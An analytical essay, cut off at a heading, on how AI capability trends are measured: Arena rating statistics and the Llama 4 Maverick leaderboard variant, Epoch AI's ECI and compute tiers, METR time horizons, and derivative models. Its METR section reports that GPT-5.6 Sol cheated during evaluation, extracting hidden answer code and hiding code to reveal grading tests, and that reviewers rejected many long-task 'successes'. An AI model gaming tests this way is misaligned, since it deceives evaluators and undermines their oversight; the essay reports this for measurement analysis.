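A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests, and one rated 200 points above should win 76%. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, the method predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared.

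Such predictions work only if the questions stay much the same, and Arena's have changed. Singh and colleagues found that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 public models they tracked had almost stopped appearing in contests, so their ratings came from an older mix of questions. In a simulation with four models, where the questions gradually shifted from one type to another, withdrawing one model halfway through changed all four ranks. The same problem affects a trend line through Arena ratings, because its early points come mostly from retired models.

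The margin of error depends on the number of votes. In a contest between equal models, each vote carries 0.25 units of Fisher information, a measure of how much the vote helps in estimating the difference in strength. After n votes, the standard error of β is 1/√(0.25n), or 2/√n. This converts to 347.4/√n rating points, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11.0 after 1,000.

### The Maverick that ranked second

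In the launch announcement, which Willison quoted, Meta praised Maverick's performance relative to its cost and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is an older rating system with a similar scale.) That score put the experimental version second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Testers then noticed that the experimental version was not the model Meta had released, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

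The version on the leaderboard was called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Arena added the version Meta had released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025). The Decoder cautioned that score differences between models were often marginal, so the fall of 30 places is an imprecise measure of the gap between the two versions.

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel called the experimental model "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena" and said Meta tries "all types of custom variants". Both quotes appear in *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, thevergetoday.pages.dev's copy of a report by The Verge.

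In a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the rated model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests for inspection and promised to update its policies. Meta had mentioned an experimental chat version at launch, but readers would have had to notice those words to realise that the rating did not apply to the model they could download.

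The rating was easy to misread even for people who knew this. The DeepLearning.AI article noted that the second-place version was not the released one, but still took its success as a sign of the growing power of open weights (model weights that anyone can download). The version whose weights Meta released ranked 32nd.

The released Maverick also scored well behind the leaders on other tests. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 133.0, compared with 144.6 for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. An analyst who entered 1417 under "Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025" would have concluded that Meta's open model had almost caught up with Google's best.

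### Counting Meta's private variants

Singh and colleagues were already investigating Arena when Llama 4 came out. Several of them work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard, and they began after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models unusually rarely. They combined records of about 2 million contests with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers.

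Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names, and the researchers found that it omits these models' contests from the data it publishes. They therefore wrote a program that collected 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025. The program asked each model what it was and who had trained it. These questions did not affect the ratings, because Arena discards votes cast after a model reveals its identity.

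On the main leaderboard, the researchers identified 27 private models from Meta, with code names such as "kronus" and "gaia", 10 from Google, and 7 from Amazon. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for questions about images, bringing Meta's total to 43.

These counts are estimates, since models can be wrong about their origins. Some of Arena's experimental systems, for example, identified themselves as ChatGPT. Seven of the 27 Meta models gave four or fewer identifying answers each. The true number could also be higher, because the researchers could not identify another 14 private models.

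The researchers showed that Meta tested 27 variants shortly before the launch. They could not see the private ratings, so they could not show that Meta chose the experimental Maverick because it had the highest rating.

Testing more variants also gives a developer more of Arena's prompts to learn from. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures of data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, the copy trained without Arena data beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 23.5% of the time, while the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 70% copy scored slightly lower than the copy without Arena data, 65.9% against 66.5%. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that an AI judge, not human voters, decides who wins on Arena-Hard. The experiment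 still suggests that a model can get better at the kind of question Arena users ask without becoming more capable in general.

### One model under two names

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

A difference of 17 points isn't surprising. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the margin for the difference was √(21² + 21²), or about 30. If these were 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Arena made the same objection, and complained that the researchers had left out the intervals even though Arena had supplied them. The revised paper of May 2025 includes them.

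The researchers also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error, so at least some of it was probably real. However, the researchers describe these as the lowest and highest scores they obtained, which would tend to exaggerate the difference.

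### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a developer submits several equally good variants and publishes only the highest rating. If the rating errors are independent and normally distributed, the published rating will exceed the true score by an average of 0.56 standard errors with two variants, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten.

Using the standard errors calculated earlier, we can convert this excess into rating points.

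| Equal variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Points after 1,000 votes each | Points after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12.8 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.9 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24.7 | 14.3 |

Most of the effect comes from the first few variants. Going from one to ten adds 9.8 points at 3,000 votes each, while going from ten to fifty adds only 4.5.

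Luck on this scale probably explains little of Maverick's fall from 2nd to 32nd. In the Aya experiments, places in the ranking were 3 to 4 points apart, so a fall of 30 places would have been roughly 100 points. The spacing near the top of the main leaderboard may have differed, but 100 points is about eight times what the best of 27 equal variants would gain by luck after 3,000 votes. Meta and Arena also agreed that the experimental version had been specially adapted for chat.

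Even a small excess in published ratings can distort a trend if it grows over time. Suppose each developer tests two equally good variants before a launch one year and ten the next, collects 3,000 votes on each variant, and publishes only the highest rating. The published ratings would rise by about 6 points even if the models had not improved.

### Arena's reply

The paper also simulates variants that differ in quality. With an average rating of 1,200, choosing the best of 20 raised the expected score by about 50 points. A summary box in the paper gives a much larger gain, about 100 points from only 10 variants. Arena replied that the simulation's results depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread in quality. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

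For identical variants, the two sides do not differ much. Singh and colleagues estimate the excess for the best of 50 variants at 17.7 points, using the approximation √(2 ln k) for k variants, which is somewhat too high for small k. The exact figure is 14.3 points.

They disagree mainly about variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues point out that the gain from choosing among such variants persists however many votes Arena collects. Arena responds that this gain is a real improvement, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. In its first reply, which The Decoder quoted, Arena said it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

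An example from the paper shows that both points are right. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant receives 3,000 votes. The best of 50 would then score about 47 points above the average variant. Random error accounts for only 40 of the total variance of 440 (6.3² + 20²), or 9%, so about 4 of the 47 points would be luck and the other 43 would be real. But the real part reflects what Arena's voters prefer, which may differ from general ability. It also belongs only to the chosen variant, so customers don't get it if the developer releases a different one, as Meta did.

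The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and wrote that only some developers seemed to know they could test several at once. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025.

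### The rules since then

Arena still lets developers test several variants privately, and it has not adopted the paper's most urgent recommendation, which was to require them to publish every result. But its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, make a repeat of the Maverick case harder. A developer that wants a rating listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

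The leaderboard now accepts only "first-party foundation models" that are available to the public worldwide. The first-party condition is recent and does not appear in the April version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

When a developer releases a model that it first tested anonymously, Arena marks the rating as preliminary until it has enough new votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena had planned to require 2,000 new votes, and only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. New votes reduce the bias from picking the best variant, but they remove it only if Arena discards the old votes. If a developer picks the best of ten equally strong variants after 3,000 votes each, that variant's rating will be 9.8 points too high on average. Adding 2,000 new votes to the old ones would reduce the excess to 9.8 × 3,000/5,000, or 5.9 points.

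Arena has sometimes recalculated ratings from recent votes alone. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it limited Claude Fable 5's ratings on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards. In May it had started counting votes from a new kind of contest, and it corrected for two biases in them, including one that favoured the answer on the left. A model's rating can therefore change even if the model doesn't, so an analyst should take all the ratings in a series from the same day's leaderboard.

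Arena now also publishes a rank spread, which is the range of ranks a model could hold, given every model's confidence interval. If two models' spreads overlap, Arena considers them tied. The spread accounts for random error in the votes, but not for the effect of choosing the best of many private variants.

### Measuring the same model twice

The two copies of Aya-Vision-8B give one measure of Arena's noise floor, the score difference that appears when the same product is measured twice. An analyst needs a similar figure for any other scale before treating a small gain as progress. Researchers can get one by deliberately testing a model twice, or sometimes by comparing the scores of a product that a company has released twice.

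Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 20 May 2025 and a stable version on 17 June. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, that the stable version had "no changes from the 05-20 preview" apart from its price. Google raised the price of a million input tokens from $0.15 to $0.30 and cut the price of a million output tokens from $3.50 to $2.50.

Epoch AI lists the two as separate models with different scores.

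| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 preview | 140.8 | 136.8–142.8 |
| May 2025 preview | 142.3 | 140.1–143.5 |
| June 2025 stable version | 140.5 | 137.6–142.1 |

If Google's description is correct, the 1.8-point drop from May to June is noise. May's lower margin is 2.2 points and June's upper margin is 1.6, which gives a margin of about 2.7 points for the difference, more than the drop itself.

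Differences in testing could easily produce such a gap. The two entries may include results from different benchmarks, and a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Epoch AI also keeps the highest score on each benchmark, which may contribute because an entry with more test runs has more chances of a lucky score.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading reasoning models are currently gaining 14 ECI points a year, so 1.8 points is about six and a half weeks of progress. An analyst who took the table at face value might conclude that Google weakened the model before its official launch. The apparent gain from the April preview to the May preview is 1.5 points, less than the gap between two entries for the same model, so these scores aren't enough to tell whether that update improved anything.

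One pair gives only a rough estimate of the noise floor, since two measurements can be close by chance even on a very noisy scale. Still, the three versions of GPT-4o span 0.6 points, well within that estimate, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's gain of 5.9 points is more than three times the estimate. The "state of the art on release" filter sets no minimum gain, so it would accept an improvement of a tenth of a point.

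A chart of ability needs a single entry for the May and June versions, dated 20 May. The best way to score it would be to refit the index with both sets of results under one name. Otherwise, the average of the two scores, 141.4, is a better estimate than the higher one, because using the higher score would repeat on a small scale the mistake of publishing only the best variant. Epoch AI already uses a single entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It lists only the 5 June preview, which Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick wrote was identical to the stable version.

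## Compute tiers and point releases in two capability trends

The ECI and METR's time horizon both follow the frontier, so each trend line depends on the few models that set records. Many of those models have names that differ from another product's by only a suffix or a decimal. Some, such as GPT-5 Pro, are compute tiers, versions that use more or less computation per answer than the standard one. Others, such as GPT-5.1, are point releases, whose names differ from their predecessors' only in the number after the decimal point.

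### Epoch AI's thirteen record-setters

Epoch AI fits one of its ECI trends to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Thirteen of them were state of the art on release between September 2024 and June 2026, and five of the thirteen are Pro tiers of another OpenAI model. (Google uses "Pro" differently, for the main large model of a generation.)

The table compares this list with a mainline list, which excludes Pro tiers, small models and versions specialised for coding. Of the remaining models, the mainline list includes only those that scored higher than every earlier one. Scores are as of 1 September 2026, when no later model had beaten Claude Fable 5, though Claude Opus 5 was within a point of it.

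| Release date | Epoch AI's frontier | ECI | Mainline frontier | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | o1-preview | 135.8 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | o1 | 142.7 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | o3 | 147.1 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | None | |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
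| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | None | |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | GPT-5.2 | 153.3 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | GPT-5.4 | 156.5 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | GPT-5.5 | 158.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

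A least-squares line through all 13 models rises by 14.2 points a year, and a line through the 11 mainline models rises by 13.3, about 6% less. Extended to 3 December 2026, the two lines reach 168.8 and 167.2. That gap equals about six weeks of progress and is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast. Epoch AI's 90% interval for a new record-setter on that date is 165.2 to 175.0.

### Which variants change the rate

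GPT-5 Pro added only 0.29 points to the record and o3-pro 0.45. Removing both leaves the rate at 14.2 points a year, because they lie close to the trend line and fairly near the middle of the series.

The other three Pro tiers add no extra points to the chart, because OpenAI released each on the same day as the standard version and only the higher of the two scores counts as the record. The slope still depends on which of the two scores the analyst uses.

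| Change, each added to those above it | ECI points a year |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 13 models | 14.2 |
| Remove o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro | 14.2 |
| Use the standard GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 instead of Pro | 13.2 |
| Use Claude Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-5.3 Codex | 13.1 |
| Use o1-preview instead of o1-mini | 13.3 |

Using scores from the more expensive Pro tier makes the trend line steeper, because the series starts without a Pro tier and Pro's lead over the standard model then grows. The lead was 0.5 points for o3-pro, 1.8 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 3.0 for GPT-5.5 Pro. This growth accounts for about one of the 14.2 points a year. Even the GPT-5.5 Pro lead is uncertain, because its margin of error is about 3.9 points if the errors in the two scores are independent.

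Epoch AI merges a model's effort settings into one entry but lists a Pro tier separately because it has its own name. Merging Pro and standard versions released on the same day would make the treatment consistent, but the rate would stay near 14.2 because each merged entry would keep the higher score.

Even when each product is counted once, the rate therefore depends on which tiers are included. A forecaster who wants to know the best performance on sale should use the Pro scores throughout, and one who wants to know how fast standard models improve should leave them out. The 14.2 figure mixes the tiers, since its early points are standard models and most of its later ones are Pro.

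### A decimal can hide a large step

Point releases need different treatment because the change in version number is a poor guide to how much the model changed. Anthropic's Claude Opus series is an example. The last column gives the gain expected between the two releases on a trend of 14.2 points a year.

| Step | Days between releases | ECI gain | Gain on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 to 4.1 | 75 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
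| Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 111 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 73 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 70 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 42 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 57 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Treating every point release as a minor variant would discard large gains along with small ones. Opus gained more from 4.5 to 4.6 than from 4.8 to 5, although only the second step changed the whole number. An analyst who kept only Opus 4 and Opus 5 would see 14 months without a release and then a jump of 18.6 points. By contrast, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7 each gained less than the 1.8 points that separate two entries for the same Gemini 2.5 Flash model.

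### Four ways to prepare the same data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether choices like these affect the conclusions drawn from capability trends by preparing the data for each of four measures in four ways.

By default, the chart includes only models that were state of the art on release, which keeps weaker models from pulling the trend line down. But the chart gets no new points until a model sets a record, so a forecaster could miss a slowdown.

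Epoch AI's "named releases" include only the mainline numbered models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This excludes minor variants, but models don't have to set a record score, so GPT-5.1 could count even though it scored slightly below GPT-5. The mainline frontier above includes only mainline models that set a record.

The "daily maximum" gives each day one value, the best score of any model released so far. A month with four releases has the same weight as a month with none, and a long wait for the next record lowers the growth rate. "Daily interpolation" also gives each day one value, but takes it from a straight line between one record and the next.

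Interpolation corrects a distortion that arises when developers release models more often. Suppose AI companies' internal models improve steadily by 12 points a year, starting from zero. The companies release one model each January for the first two years, then one every month in the third. The best public model's score averages 0 points in the first year, 12 in the second and 29.5 in the third. Progress seems to speed up from 12 points a year to 17.5, but only because customers no longer wait a year for each improvement. With daily interpolation, every day's value lies on the true line, so the measured rate stays at 12.

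In this example, the state-of-the-art filter also gives the right rate, because every release lies on the true line. But when the real rate changes, a fit with one point per record gives more weight to the period with more records. Seven of Epoch AI's 13 models came out in the first 13 months of the series and six in the last seven months.

For the same 13 models up to June 2026, the choice of preparation matters about as much as the choice between Pro and standard versions.

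| Preparation | ECI points a year |
|---|---|
| State of the art on release | 14.2 |
| Daily maximum | 14.7 |
| Daily interpolation | 13.9 |
| Mainline models that set records | 13.3 |

Extending the daily maximum to 1 September 2026 adds another 12 weeks without a record and lowers its rate from 14.7 to 14.5. The other rows would stay the same.

Epoch AI then fitted eight kinds of curve to each prepared dataset, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. To compare them, it fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the test. It also checked whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the days, would change which curve predicted best.

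The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described these trends best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI reported that its main conclusions held under all four ways of preparing the data.

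The effect of variant names is small compared with the acceleration. Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning rises by about 6.4 points a year, so reasoning models improved 2.2 times as fast using the full list and 2.1 times as fast using the mainline list. Epoch AI's earlier analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration in the ECI from April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's measure from October 2024.

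The agreement is about whether progress accelerated, which is an easier question than how fast it will continue. For any one measure, Epoch AI found several other accelerating curves that predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so it could not determine a growth rate. It also cautioned that the three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

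### Which models METR measures

METR's time horizons raise a different selection problem, because METR measures far fewer models than the ECI covers and chooses which ones. Few compute tiers could distort the trend, since METR has measured none of the OpenAI Pro models listed above.

Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR. Its staff choose the software that lets the model use tools, run about 1,000 attempts, and review any that look like cheating. METR prioritizes models whose results it needs to assess risks from AI autonomy, and sometimes measures others to answer a research question. It warns readers not to treat its list of measured models as a complete record of the most capable ones. In May 2026 the list lacked Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

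On the ECI, Opus 4.7 scored below GPT-5.4, which was already out, so omitting it probably wouldn't affect a frontier trend. Omitting GPT-5.5 matters more because it set a mainline record.

METR also shortened its list of models when it moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, remeasuring only 14 of its 33 earlier models. Some of the others were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software around them, so METR kept their old estimates for its long-run trend. It left out other models because they had been far from the frontier at release and were unlikely to affect the trend line.

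The essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that three things together make steady doubling an almost automatic result: METR adds a model mainly when it expects the model to push the frontier, developers train their models on the kinds of task METR uses, and METR assumes a particular S-shaped curve when it converts successes into a time horizon. The essay adds that only 14 tasks in the original set took people between one and four hours, the range in which the frontier moved during 2025, so solving one or two more of them could raise a model's horizon noticeably.

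A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, fitted a different curve to the success rates and still found exponential growth. Another reader pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that solving more tasks raises the horizon, but the trend depends on when models solve them. If models had not improved for a year, no choice of curve would have produced a doubling every few months.

METR also publishes results that don't set records. Its policy is to report any estimate it is confident in once the model is public, and its estimates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both well below the record at the time.

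The ECI can be used to roughly test the objection, because it covers the models that METR skipped as well as those it measured. Among the models METR had measured on its current tasks, eight released between September 2024 and March 2026 each have a higher ECI than every earlier reasoning model in that group. A line through those eight rises by 13.0 ECI points a year, compared with 13.4 for Epoch AI's full frontier and 12.7 for the mainline frontier over the same period. METR's choice of models therefore seems to have had little effect on the slope, at least until March 2026.

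The essay's argument about METR's choice of tasks is stronger, and the test does not address it. In a January post about the measure's limitations, METR (2026) agreed that the small number of tasks was becoming a problem, especially for tasks longer than two hours. The ECI is also not completely independent evidence, because METR's time horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI combines to produce it.

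### Doubling in 196 days or 131

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and reported that it doubles about every seven months. METR's exact figure for 2019 to 2025 on the original tasks is 196 days, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223. For models released since 2023, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158, based on METR's data file as of October 2026. This is a slight update from the 131 days reported in January.

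The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more than variant names do. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the older tasks and is 131 days on the current ones. METR attributes the change to lower estimates for early models and higher ones for recent models, probably because the new tasks have a slightly different range of difficulty. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 also shortens the doubling time on the current tasks, to 89 days.

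An independent analysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, modelled each task's difficulty separately instead of assuming that tasks of the same length are equally hard. It found a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1 months), almost exactly METR's 131 days.

Four growth curves fitted the data about equally well. In the analysis, the time horizon reaches one month in September 2028 if it keeps doubling at a steady rate, or in November 2027 if it follows an accelerating curve. A METR researcher replied that the older data, going back to 2019, would probably favour steady doubling or only slightly faster growth.

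### What 45 days of progress looks like

If horizons double every 131 days, a model released 45 days after another should have a horizon about 1.27 times as long (2^(45/131)). Gaps of that size are common, since the records in Epoch AI's list came 53 days apart on average. The uncertainty in each METR estimate is much larger than this increase. The horizons below come from Metavert's reading of the data file.

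| Model | Release | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 | 153.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 | 155.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 | 154.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 | 156.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 | None |

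A nine-hour time horizon lies inside all six intervals. The two measures also rank the models differently. GPT-5.4 scores higher than Opus 4.6 on the ECI but has less than half of Opus 4.6's time horizon, so a model can be on one frontier and not the other.

As with the ECI versions, the test is whether a gain exceeds its margin of error. Here the calculation uses logarithms, because time horizons grow by multiplication. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 is 2.1 times its estimate, and the estimate for GPT-5.2 is 1.8 times its lower limit. If the errors are independent, they combine into a margin of error of a factor of 2.6. GPT-5.2's horizon was only 1.2 times that of Opus 4.5, which is within that margin.

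The horizon doubled in the 56 days between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but this gain is also within its margin, a factor of 3.2. The gain becomes clear only over a longer stretch. Mythos Preview's horizon was 3.6 times as long as that of Opus 4.5, which exceeds the margin of 2.8.

The real margins are somewhat smaller, because all the models attempt the same tasks and the same ones tend to be hard for all of them. Even so, METR saw little point in caring whether a model was just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above it. The post's writer had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

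### How the analysis moves the newest point

Choices in the analysis add to this uncertainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested many of them on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. METR models the probability that an AI system completes a task as

1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, METR's software also mistakenly included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve extends further into long tasks, so the penalty lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. For Opus 4.6, the correction reduced the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 12.0.

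Similarly, failures on easy tasks can raise a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Removing the failures on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% success at a shorter task length.

A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduces the Opus 4.6 estimate from 12.0 hours to 7.2. Nearly all the difference comes from a group of AI research problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the research problems. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often changing estimates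 by a factor of two in either direction.

The hardest case so far is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depends on how the analyst scores cheating. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

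METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Epoch AI later gave the model an ECI of 161.1, slightly below Claude Fable 5's, which is consistent with that judgement.

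At a doubling time of 131 days, each of these choices is equivalent to a certain amount of progress.

| Model | Choice | Horizon (hours) | Equivalent on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Remove the penalty on steep curves | 14.5 to 12.0 | 36 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Treat all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 12 to 9 | 54 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Use only private tasks | 12.0 to 7.2 | 97 days |
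| GPT-5.6 Sol | Discard cheating instead of counting it as failure | 11.3 to 71 | 347 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Count cheating as success | 11.3 to over 270 | Over 600 days |

Cheating affects more than one model. Metavert cites a May 2026 METR report which found that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the attempts initially scored as successes. If cheating becomes more common in newer models, a lenient scoring rule would raise the later points more than the earlier ones and make the trend steeper.

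### The smallest step each measure can detect

The margin of error on the ECI gap between consecutive records is typically about 3 points, again assuming independent errors. Of the 12 steps in Epoch AI's list, only the 6.0-point jump from o1-mini to o1 exceeds its margin. For the 2026 models, the margins range from 3.3 to 4.5 points, or about 12 to 16 weeks of progress at the current rate.

METR's measure needs a longer gap between releases. The factor of 2.6 between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 is a 95% margin. At the 90% level that Epoch AI uses, the margin would be about 2.2, a gain that takes five months on the trend. Neither measure can reliably show that a model is better than one released six weeks earlier, unless the improvement is much larger than usual.

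The slopes are more certain than the steps, because the total rise is large compared with the errors. Epoch AI's frontier rose by 25.8 points in 21 months. The usual formula gives its slope a standard error of about 0.6 points a year, although it treats the 13 models as independent observations. METR's trend since 2019 runs from seconds to hours, and METR notes that the slope is nearly the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

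An analyst could require each new record to beat the last by more than the 1.8-point difference between the two Gemini 2.5 Flash entries. That would remove o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Fable 5 from Epoch AI's list, leaving nine models and raising the rate from 14.2 to 14.4 points a year. Three Pro tiers would remain, so the analyst would still have to decide how much computation per answer the trend should allow.

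## One model's weights under another developer's name

When a developer publishes open weights, another company can download them, train them further and sell the result under its own name. A new developer's name on a chart of AI models is therefore not proof that one more company can train such a model from scratch.

A developer can build on another developer's weights in several ways. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, usually with a fairly small set of examples or with reinforcement learning. Continued pretraining resumes the original kind of training on more text, sometimes trillions of tokens. A developer can also remove parts of the model (pruning), or copy its weights into a larger model and train that (upcycling). In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) count the weights produced by all of these methods as related to the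 originals, but they don't count two models trained separately on the same data as related.

A derivative may be much better than its base, so it can deserve a point on a chart of what customers can buy, but it is misleading in a comparison of who can build models. If an American company builds on Chinese weights, the skill and computing power behind the base count as American on a chart organised by headquarters. Newcomers also seem to catch up faster than they could have alone. Because a base and its derivatives tend to share strengths and weaknesses, they have a smaller effective sample size than the same number of unrelated models.

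### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor did not mention a base model when it launched Composer 2 (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source Kimi K2.5*, 2026). Users noticed references to Kimi and pressed the company, which confirmed the connection (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, 2026). Moonshot AI agreed in a post that Willison reproduced, so the model's origin is not in dispute.

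Cursor's technical report also gives scores for both models, which makes it possible to calculate the gain over the base.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None | 61.3 | 25.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 8.6 or 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 14.4 or 10.9 |

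On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software problems, Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 nearly disappears if the analyst uses Moonshot's own score for Kimi K2.5. Neither Cursor's score for Kimi K2.5 nor Moonshot's allows a completely fair comparison. Cursor tested Kimi K2.5 with the same tools and software it had used to train Composer 2, which puts Kimi K2.5 at a disadvantage, while Moonshot may have used a set-up that suited its model. Cursor describes the two models as performing similarly on this benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, the gain is more than ten points with either developer's score for Kimi K2.5. The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, so that gain may reflect work in Cursor's product more than programming in general.

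eWeek reported that Cursor's Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from Moonshot's base model. The Decoder gave the same figure but described it as a share of pretraining. If the figure refers to all the computation, Cursor's training used about three times as much as Moonshot's.

### The allegation against Pangu Pro

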